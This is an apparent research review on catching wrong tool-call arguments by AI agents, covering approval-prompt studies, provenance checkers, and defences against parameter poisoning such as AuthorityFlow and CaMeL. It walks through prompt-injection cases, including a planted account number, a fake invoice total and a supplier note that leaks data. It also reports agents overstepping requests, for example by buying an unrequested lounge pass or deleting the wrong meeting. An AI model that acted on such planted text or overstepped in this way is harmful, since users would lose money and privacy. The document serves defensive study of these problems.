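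The altered values should resemble real errors. A date that is off by 180 days may be much easier to notice than one that is off by a day, and an extra zero, a similar name and a planted account number call for different kinds of checking. The best source would be wrong calls that agents have made, with results reported separately for each type of error.

Benchmarks should report misses and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy score hides the trade-off between them. If one call in 100 is wrong, a guard that approves every call is 99% accurate but catches no errors. Benchmarks should also put questions about unclear requests, such as which of two Daniels to pay, in a separate category.

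The test also has to account for how rare wrong calls are in practice. If *p* is the share of calls that are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of warnings that are justified is *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*). The guard in the earlier example missed 10% of wrong calls and raised false alarms on 5% of correct ones. With those rates fixed, the share of its warnings that are justified depends only on *p*.

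| Wrong calls | Warnings that are justified |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

This guard would look excellent on a benchmark in which half the calls are wrong, yet nearly all its warnings could be false in daily use. For software that judges each call separately, researchers can test equal numbers of correct and wrong calls, then calculate what share of warnings would be false at a realistic *p*. This isn't reliable for people, whose attention may drift when almost every call is correct, so a test of human reviewers has to include long runs of correct calls.

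Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many correct calls. If a guard raises no false alarms in *n* correct calls, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 3,000 correct payments without a false alarm to show that the guard interrupts fewer than one in 1,000.

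## Whether people catch wrong arguments when asked to approve

A confirmation prompt protects a user only if she reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which most people approved a dangerous command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command.

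People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Session length may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language-model classifier judges tool calls instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

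This is good evidence that people click through prompts, but it comes from a company explaining why it was replacing those prompts with its own product. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. Knowing that someone was evaluating them, however, could have made them more careful.

The experiment used plainly dangerous commands, which is its main limitation as evidence about wrong arguments. Auto mode is designed to stop destructive or irreversible actions, and a $300 transfer to a friend looks harmless even if the amount should have been $30. The experiment doesn't measure how often people or the classifier would catch such an error. Still, someone who overlooks an obviously dangerous command probably won't notice an extra zero in an amount.

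The 89% is also hard to judge without a false alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives one for a version of the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

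One of the post's examples is close to a wrong-argument call. A user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the user never said which job she meant.

### Habituation

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often than single commands.

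This problem existed in software long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from the early 2010s, which found that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The effect of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design. People who see a prompt repeatedly can learn to dismiss it without reading it, which psychologists call habituation.

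When people approve requests without reading them, a tool that learns from those approvals can make the problem worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. For example, a tool shouldn't stop asking a user about transfers just because she approved 50 of them without reading them.

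Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount.

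People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but these participants saw only 18 prompts, should have refused more than a third of them, and didn't have to understand any shell commands.

Participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time, $12 of travel insurance 35% of the time, and a public post announcing that the user was travelling 21% of the time. They may have been judging whether an action seemed reasonable rather than whether the task called for it. If so, they might also approve a payment to the wrong Daniel, since that would seem reasonable too.

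Another 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions in them, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see its prompts. But seeing fewer prompts didn't make this group more careful.

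### Obvious errors and subtle ones

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether people catch a wrong argument is nearly twenty years old. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied banks that confirm each payment by text message. The bank texts the customer the destination account number and a code, and the customer approves the payment by copying the code to the bank's website. In their simulated bank, the message sometimes showed a different account number from the one the customer intended.

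Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* reports that 21% of false payments went through when five or more digits were different, and 61% when only one was.

These customers at least had a number to compare with the message. The user in the Daniel example didn't include a number in her request, so she could fail to notice the thief's number even though all eight digits differ from her friend's.

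People also miss subtle errors when they have much longer to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete a series of programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, much as a format check doesn't catch a wrong amount that is correctly formatted. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

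They left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on the others, though part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code.

A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

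Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Li and colleagues conclude that warnings should interrupt the work and be easy to verify.

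### Four approval screens

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues likewise traced some of the file damage in their reports to uninformative prompts. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of showing more information in the prompt.

In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data she wanted to keep private.

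The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
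| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor scenario, the stated consequence was that the agent would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. This wasn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction.

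Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The last screen also saved about five seconds per decision, only just more than chance could explain.

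Seeing the exact arguments might have helped more if the faults had been in the arguments. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, as with `report.csv`, reviewers had to know about earlier steps to see the fault. The remaining third are more like wrong-argument calls because the fault was visible in the call itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. People approved 10 of 40 such requests when shown the log and 7 of 40 when shown the stated consequence.

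Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably miss more in real use, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave people a reason to stay alert.

The more detailed screens also led people to refuse some legitimate requests, 8.3% with the short description and 14.2% with the stated consequence. The difference between these two rates is too small to be sure of.

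### Faster checking and false confidence

A screen that makes checking easier can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent that ran on GPT-5. Half the answers were wrong. On the standard screen, participants could read the agent's steps. A redesigned screen added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

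Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Their accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new screen and 73% with the old. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These estimates are all rough because there were only 12 participants.

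The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly thought it had met. A payment prompt that displays "matches your request" would have the same weakness if the agent decided whether the payment matched.

The list of assumptions is more promising. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. If the agent had listed the price as an estimate, the others would have known which figure to check.

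### When asking is worth it

Since people's attention is limited, an agent should ask when the answer is likely to matter. Horvitz set out the basic reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using a method that compares the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. In lecture slides on the method, Mutlu explains that two probability thresholds separate these options.

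For an agent that is ready to act, a simple version of the rule is enough. Asking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the call is wrong, *L* is the loss if it runs, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose one payment in 100 is wrong and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. Reading a prompt takes about 24 seconds, close to the median for the screen with exact arguments. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, each prompt costs her about 20 cents of time.

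For the $30 payment, the expected loss is 0.01 × $30, or 30 cents, so asking is just worth it. For a $30,000 payment, the expected loss is $300, which is 1,500 times the cost of asking.

But this assumes the user catches every wrong call. If she catches only a share *d* of them, the rule becomes *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

| Share of errors the user catches | Benefit of asking, $30 payment | Benefit of asking, $30,000 payment |
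|---|---|---|
| All | 30 cents | $300 |
| Half | 15 cents | $150 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 4 cents | $41 |

If asking costs 20 cents, asking about the $30 payment is no longer worthwhile once the user misses half the errors. Asking about the $30,000 payment is worthwhile in every row, but it still leaves an expected loss of $259 in the last row, so a payment of that size needs another check as well as a prompt.

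The rule also has to use the amount in the call, which may not be the amount the user intends. If she wants to pay $30 and the agent writes 300, up to $300 is at risk. Even if she catches only half of such errors, asking her to approve is worth $1.50.

The chance of error should also be specific to the call. If the address book holds two Daniels and nothing indicates which one she means, the chance is about one in two, even though the average may be one payment in 100. A 20-cent question then prevents an expected loss of about $15, because she will almost certainly know the answer.

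Each unnecessary prompt may also make the user less likely to read the next one properly. That would raise the cost of asking above the 20 cents of reading time, though nobody has measured this effect in dollars. Other actions need their own estimates of the loss, because moving a file to the recycle bin is easy to undo, while permanently deleting the only copy might destroy weeks of work.

### Checkpoints in long tasks

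The rule treats each action separately, but in a long task, an early error can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out where an agent should stop for the user to check its progress. Its model is based on how eight people dealt with errors. They looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

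Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The model calculates the expected time to finish the task as:

```
T(i, j) = time to check step j
        + P(no error between i and j) × best(j)
        + sum over each step m from i+1 to j:
            P(first error is at m) × [time to find it + time to correct it
                                      + time to redo steps m to j + best(m − 1)]
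```

Here `best(j)` is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, over all ways of placing the later checks. A program works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check for each step.

Frequent checks take more of the user's time, but if she waits longer between them, the agent is more likely to have made an error, and she has more steps to search and the agent more to redo. In the model's shopping task, the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so the chance that it has made no error is 59% after four steps (0.875⁴) and 34% after eight.

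Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking during the task, rather than once at the end, reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

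Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they check, which the results above make doubtful.

For payments, the larger problem is that the model accounts only for time. It treats an error as something the agent can fix by redoing the step, and its checks come after the steps have run, which is too late for many transfers. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is, and for a payment this check has to come before the call runs.

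### What a prompt should show

The evidence favours a prompt that shows the value, its source, and how it differs from the request. Nobody in these studies tested that exact combination on wrong arguments, so it is a design to try, not a proven remedy. For the three faulty payments to Daniel, it might look like this:

| Value to approve | Source | Difference from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: **$300** | None found | You wrote "$30" |
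| Recipient: **Daniel Reed** | Your address book | You wrote "Daniel", and your address book also has Daniel Reyes |
| Account: **88350912** | An email received today | You gave no account number, and your address book has 20417736 for Daniel Reyes |

The value shown to the user should come from the call that will run, because the agent's description could list $30 when the call contains 300. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking the details from a separate monitor for this reason, and checking again if anything changes after the user approves.

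Knowing where each value came from helps the user decide which ones to check. She has little reason to check an account number from her own address book, but she might well phone Daniel about one that arrived by email today.

Software should check for differences wherever it can, because people often miss them. A program comparing two account numbers will detect a single changed digit every time, while most of the customers in the simulated bank missed it. Software can't always interpret a vague request correctly, so the prompt should quote the user's own words and let her open the email or address book entry, so that she can reject a wrong comparison.

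If the prompt for a large payment also includes a retyping check like the one in the hospital trial, she should type the amount before she sees the agent's figure.

Approval prompts also need options beyond "approve" and "deny". When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed people using an agent that paused for permission, several wanted to suggest an alternative. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. A user who notices that the agent is about to send Daniel $300 instead of $30 still wants to pay him, so the prompt should let her correct the amount and send it.

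## Checks that trace each value to its source

Before a call runs, a guard can do some of this checking itself by looking up where each value came from. Database researchers call the record of a value's origin its provenance. *ToolFence* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, records provenance with one of three labels: "user" if the value appears word for word in the user's request, "tool" if the agent copied it from a tool's result, and "model" otherwise.

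In the Daniel example, the $300 would get the label "model", because it isn't in the context. Daniel Reed's account number and the thief's would both get the label "tool", because one came from the address book and the other from the mailbox. So the labels alone are enough to catch only one of the three wrong payments.

### Values that follow from the context

Exact matching would also stop many correct calls. Suppose a user writes that they owe two months' rent at $850 a month. A payment of $1,700 is right, although the number 1,700 appears nowhere. ProvenanceGuard, which She and colleagues built, accepts the payment because the amount follows from what the user wrote. It requires every value it checks to follow from evidence in the user's request or in the results of earlier tool calls.

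Some arguments shouldn't have a source. If a user asks her agent to email the landlord, the landlord's address should come from the context, but the agent is supposed to write the message itself. In ProvenanceGuard's terminology, the address is a derivable argument and the message is a generative one. ProvenanceGuard checks only derivable arguments, so it would miss a wrong start time in the text of a workshop announcement that the agent wrote.

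ProvenanceGuard checks each proposed call in three stages and blocks it at the first failure.

1. **Tool.** Software lets the call through if the tool only looks something up. For tools that change something, a language model judges whether the tool suits the current step of the agent's plan.
2. **Arguments.** A language model picks out the derivable arguments and looks for evidence for each. It also judges whether the call as a whole would accomplish the step.
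3. **Interpretation.** A language model judges whether the context supports more than one possible action. If it does, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call so that the application can ask the user what she meant.

The $300 payment should fail at the second stage. The payment to Daniel Reed should pass that stage because his name and account number are in the address book. It should fail at the third stage because a payment to Daniel Reyes has just as much support.

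Letting lookups through keeps the guard from interrupting harmless work, but the guard can then miss mistakes made during a lookup. If the agent searches the wrong month and pays the amount on the wrong invoice, that amount still has a real source.

The first two stages also rely on the agent's own plan. If the agent misread the request when it made the plan, a call can match the plan and still be wrong, as She et al. acknowledge.

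### Why the last stage hides the call

At the third stage, the language model doesn't see the agent's proposed call. She and colleagues worried that a model that saw it might rationalise the agent's choice, or look for an alternative just to object. For the same reason, it is better to ask a colleague "Which Daniel does she mean?" than "She means Daniel Reed, doesn't she?"

The second stage can't work this way, because it has to find evidence for a particular value. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that looking for such evidence makes a checker easier to mislead. The paper tested models as judges, which read the context and a proposed value and score how likely the value is to be right. In one experiment, four judges were also given passages from the agent's history that contained the proposed value. Three of them then accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong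 values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 2. The passages were weak evidence, because a wrong number that the agent copied from a search result will always appear in that search result.

Ma and colleagues propose a different method, DeRef. A separate model reads the full history without seeing the proposed value and writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then reads this note alongside the proposed value.

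Each method's score is the probability that a judge rates a random correct value above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. On a set of multi-step tasks such as travel booking, Qwen3.8-27B reached 78.9% without help, 88.1% with ProvenanceGuard-style evidence, and 95.1% with DeRef. DeRef also did better than ProvenanceGuard-style evidence in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark tested.

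The same experiments show why a tracing check can stop correct calls. In one case, an agent needed details of a rental car and used the correct vehicle number from a long search result. The judges received only the first 1,000 characters of that result, and the number came later, so all four rejected the call. Developers often shorten old tool results to save space, and a guard that reads the shortened version will have the same problem.

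Judges can wrongly reject default values even when no required information is missing. A tool's schema may specify a value to use when the user doesn't mention one. Ma and colleagues found that seven judges accepted correct defaults between 14 and 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. They didn't test the strongest commercial models as judges, so the effect may be smaller with those. ProvenanceGuard may have the same weakness, because it looks for evidence in the request and earlier results, while defaults are in the tool's documentation.

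### Tests on 11 models

ProvenanceGuard was tested on recorded runs from two benchmarks. One was *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office with 690 tasks and 26 tools for email, calendars, customer records and similar work. The best agent at the time, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. Some of its errors were wrong arguments. Asked to forward emails to a colleague called Fatima, it made up the address fatima@example.com instead of looking hers up. It also deleted the wrong meeting when asked to cancel the next one with Nadia.

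A tracing check should stop the email, because the address has no source. The mistaken deletion could be harder to catch. If the meeting's number came from an earlier search, it has a source, so the checker also has to detect that the number belongs to the wrong meeting.

From GPT-4's runs, She and colleagues took 62 in which the agent made a wrong change and 326 in which it completed all or part of the task without one. From the other benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, they took tasks that lacked information the agent needed, ran them with GPT-5 and labelled the results by hand. This gave 148 runs with an unjustified action and 34 without.

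Eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each served as the checker and judged the runs in three ways. The first used a prompt that asked whether the action matched what the user wanted, the second added instructions to look for provenance, and the third used ProvenanceGuard's separate stages. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| | Direct question | Provenance in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
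|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Errors missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The large drop from 44.3% to 2.1% mostly measures how well the guard detects ambiguity, because nearly all of those errors came from an agent that guessed when it should have asked, as with the two Daniels. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors, including wrong arguments, and the guard still missed almost one in five of them.

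The WorkBench result also varied a lot between models. With ProvenanceGuard, Gemini 3 Flash missed 0.3% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 51%. GPT-5 missed 7.4%, more than the 2.3% it missed when asked directly, though the difference could be due to chance. But the direct question also led GPT-5 to interrupt 45.2% of the successful runs, compared with 13.2% under ProvenanceGuard, and a checker that interrupts more often tends to miss fewer errors.

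With only 62 errors, a single model's miss rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The 34 correct runs are too few to tell whether the rise in interruptions from 10.9% to 14.5% is real, and She and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The runs also averaged just over two steps, so they provide little evidence about long tasks in which a value passes through many tools.

ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls and about 1.1 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. With the fast model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it took 2.9 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a bank transfer, but it would add up for a coding agent that edits hundreds of files.

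### What this means for 10,000 tasks

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and makes an error in 100 of them. At the average WorkBench rates, ProvenanceGuard would stop 81.3% of the errors, or about 81, and interrupt 13.0% of the 9,900 successful tasks, or about 1,290.

| Out of 10,000 tasks | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 68 | 81 |
| Errors missed | 32 | 19 |
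| Successful tasks interrupted | 3,089 | 1,287 |

ProvenanceGuard is better on every measure, but only 6% of its warnings would concern a real error, so it would still interrupt about 16 successful tasks for each error it stopped.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error, as in the rule for when an agent should ask. If each interruption takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time, stopping one error costs about $3.40, provided she recognises the error when the guard shows it to her. That is worth paying to prevent a wrong rent payment but not a misfiled email.

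These numbers are illustrative, and the one-in-100 error rate is an assumption, although it isn't far from what the best agents achieve. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks and took a harmful wrong action in 1.9%, compared with 26% for GPT-4 in 2024. Weaker models were much worse, with Mistral Small 4 at 44.3%. These rates include errors other than wrong arguments, and some models may have seen the tasks in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2024.

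The guard's miss rate might also differ for a current agent, because She and colleagues measured it on GPT-4's errors. Styles and Miller report that the best models have almost stopped inventing email addresses, which are among the easiest errors to trace. The remaining errors are subtler. In one task, the user wanted a meeting with Dmitri if he had any overdue tasks. He had none, but two were due that day, and the agent booked the meeting anyway. Dmitri's name and the meeting's title and length all came from the user's request, so a check on those values would find nothing wrong.

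Some of the 1,287 interruptions would be reasonable, because an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an unclear request meant. Some of the 62 errors may not have been errors, because Styles and Miller had to correct the wording or answer key for 56 of the 690 tasks.

### When the wrong value has a source

The thief's account number would probably pass ProvenanceGuard's second stage, because the guard treats earlier tool results as evidence and the agent found the number in an email that says it is Daniel's. If the agent had also looked in the address book, the third stage might detect that there are two possible accounts. If the agent looked only in the email, there would be no conflict to detect. The guard is designed for honest errors, and attacks are outside its scope.

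Other guards have the same gap. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who tamper with tool descriptions. In one step, a language model looks for suspicious arguments and is told that a recipient who appears in earlier results "is not suspicious". This rule avoids many false alarms, but it also leads the model to accept a recipient that an attacker planted in those results.

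Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack, called parameter poisoning, in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. They point out that a changed argument isn't suspicious by itself. People do move house, change banks and send corrected invoices.

The planted value doesn't have to appear in the call. In an example from the survey of prompt injection by Wang and colleagues, a different research group, the user wants to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker plants a false total, presented as a correction, and the agent halves it. The resulting amount follows from the context, just as $1,700 followed from two months' rent.

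The guard therefore has to assess the source as well as find it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' actions, likewise treats whether a call's arguments come from trusted or authorised sources as a separate question.

### Which source may set which argument

A check needs to consider which arguments a source may influence, as well as whether the source is trusted. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not influence the recipient. A guard that can only allow or block the whole email must either block a legitimate summary or let a page change who receives it.

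The PACT system gives each argument a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for a message, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. When the agent combines several values, the result gets the lowest level of trust among them. An attacker therefore can't make a planted value look trustworthy by having the agent pass it through another tool.

PACT applies the same rules to a tool for every request. AuthorityFlow, the defence from Wang, Ma and colleagues, also takes the request into account. The agent should be allowed to take the amount from an emailed invoice if the user says "Pay the invoice Daniel sent me", but not if she says "Pay Daniel the $30 I owe him".

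AuthorityFlow first divides everything the agent has read into pieces, so that all the text in a piece has the same origin and the same people can change it. One record can contain several pieces. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the bank's software fills in the amounts, but anyone who sends money can write the note that goes with it. AuthorityFlow rates the basic trustworthiness of each piece as high, low or unknown. A claim in the text that it is official doesn't raise the rating.

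Next, a language model uses the user's request and the tools' documentation to decide which facts each piece may establish. For "Pay Daniel the $30 I owe him", the request may establish the payee and the amount, and the address book may establish his account number. AuthorityFlow freezes this list before it examines any proposed value.

The order matters because a planted message usually comes with an explanation. If a checker saw the thief's account number first, along with a note that Daniel had changed banks, it might decide that an email from Daniel is a normal source for his bank details. If the list of accepted sources is already fixed, the note can't change it.

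When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow works out which facts each important argument depends on, and which pieces of text support each fact. In the dinner example, the amount depends on the total and on the user's instruction to pay half. The argument passes only if every one of these facts passes two tests:

```
accept(argument) = for every fact behind it:
                     the cited text supports the fact
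                     AND the request allows that text to establish the fact
```

The thief's email passes the first test, since it clearly gives 88350912 as Daniel's account. It fails the second, so AuthorityFlow blocks the payment.

### Results on FactAuthBench

To test this, Wang, Ma and colleagues built FactAuthBench, which has 144 pairs of cases in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Both cases in a pair have the same user request, but only one contains text from an attacker. An attack succeeds if the value the attacker wanted appears in a call that runs. The results below are for an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B.

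| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 25.69% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |
| CaMeL | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |

AuthorityFlow cut successful attacks from 134 to 13, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 130 to 119. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions, helped much less. This makes sense, because a false account number can do damage as plain data, without giving the agent any instruction.

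Blocking a poisoned call protects the user's money, but Daniel still doesn't get paid. AuthorityFlow alone completed only 27.08% of the tasks under attack. In the "with repair" version, another step proposes a new value after a block, and that value has to pass the same tests. This more than doubled the share of tasks completed without letting any additional attacks through.

In one of two variants of AuthorityFlow, the researchers removed the test of whether a source had permission, but kept the tracing and the test of whether the text supported the value. Attacks succeeded 62.50% of the time. The remaining checks, which are roughly what ProvenanceGuard's second stage does, prevented only about a third of the attacks.

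The other variant gave each source a fixed level of trust for all requests. It stopped attacks about as well as the full version (7.64% succeeded), but the agent completed only 59.72% of ordinary tasks. Taking the request into account mainly prevents false alarms. A guard that ignores the request might reject the amount on an invoice even though the user asked the agent to pay it.

These results call for caution because the same researchers built the defence and the benchmark, and with 144 cases, the true rate of successful attacks could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3.6-27B as the checker, 24.31% of attacks succeeded. The main experiments don't include attackers who knew how AuthorityFlow worked and wrote their text to get around it. Results were similar for an agent running on GPT-4o, though that model dates from 2024. Successful attacks fell from 57.64%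 to 5.56%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.94% to 73.61%.

### CaMeL's stricter separation

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, let through only one attack in the 144 cases. It uses one language model to plan the task from the user's request and another to process untrusted content in isolation, so the content can't rewrite the plan. Software then tracks where data goes and enforces rules about which data each tool may receive.

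However, many legitimate tasks fail with CaMeL. On FactAuthBench, an agent with CaMeL completed 63 ordinary tasks, compared with 130 for the undefended agent. Two other groups found the same pattern on AgentDojo, the benchmark that FactAuthBench extends. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) combined AgentDojo with a similar benchmark and found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of normal runs to succeed. CaMeL averaged 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as their own system. Fan and colleagues found that an agent on GPT-4o-mini completed 30.9% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, 46.4% with PACT, and 59.8% with no defence.

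All three comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival system, and none tested CaMeL with the newest models. But their results are similar enough that CaMeL probably does make agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. An agent that fails at half its work may still be acceptable for large company payments, where staff can handle the rest by hand, but few people would put up with it for everyday errands.

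Fan and colleagues report that PACT stopped all 27 attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because 24 of those attacks failed without any defence and PACT had to stop only three more.

### Errors in the record itself

All these guards need an accurate record of where each value came from, and that record can be wrong. PACT builds it automatically by matching text, applying fixed rules and asking a language model about unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it identified the correct source 77.4% of the time and the correct role for an argument 87.1% of the time. When Fan and colleagues supplied perfect records in 17 test scenarios, PACT made no errors, so most of its remaining failures come from the records rather than the rule it applies to them.

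Agent-Sentry asks the agent to report the source of each argument. This is convenient, but an agent misled by planted text may also report the wrong source, so Agent-Sentry checks whether the value appears in the source the agent named.

It then evaluates the call in up to three steps. A classifier compares the call with patterns from earlier runs, including where the arguments came from. If the result is unclear, software checks sensitive values against a list of known values from trusted sources. A language model evaluates the remaining cases, which made up only 3.1% of actions in one test.

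Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of normal runs, but they had fitted that version's rules to the same runs they tested it on. When they kept the test runs separate, the same design blocked 93.2% of attacks but allowed only 87.1% of normal runs. The second pair of figures is a better guide to how it would handle new requests.

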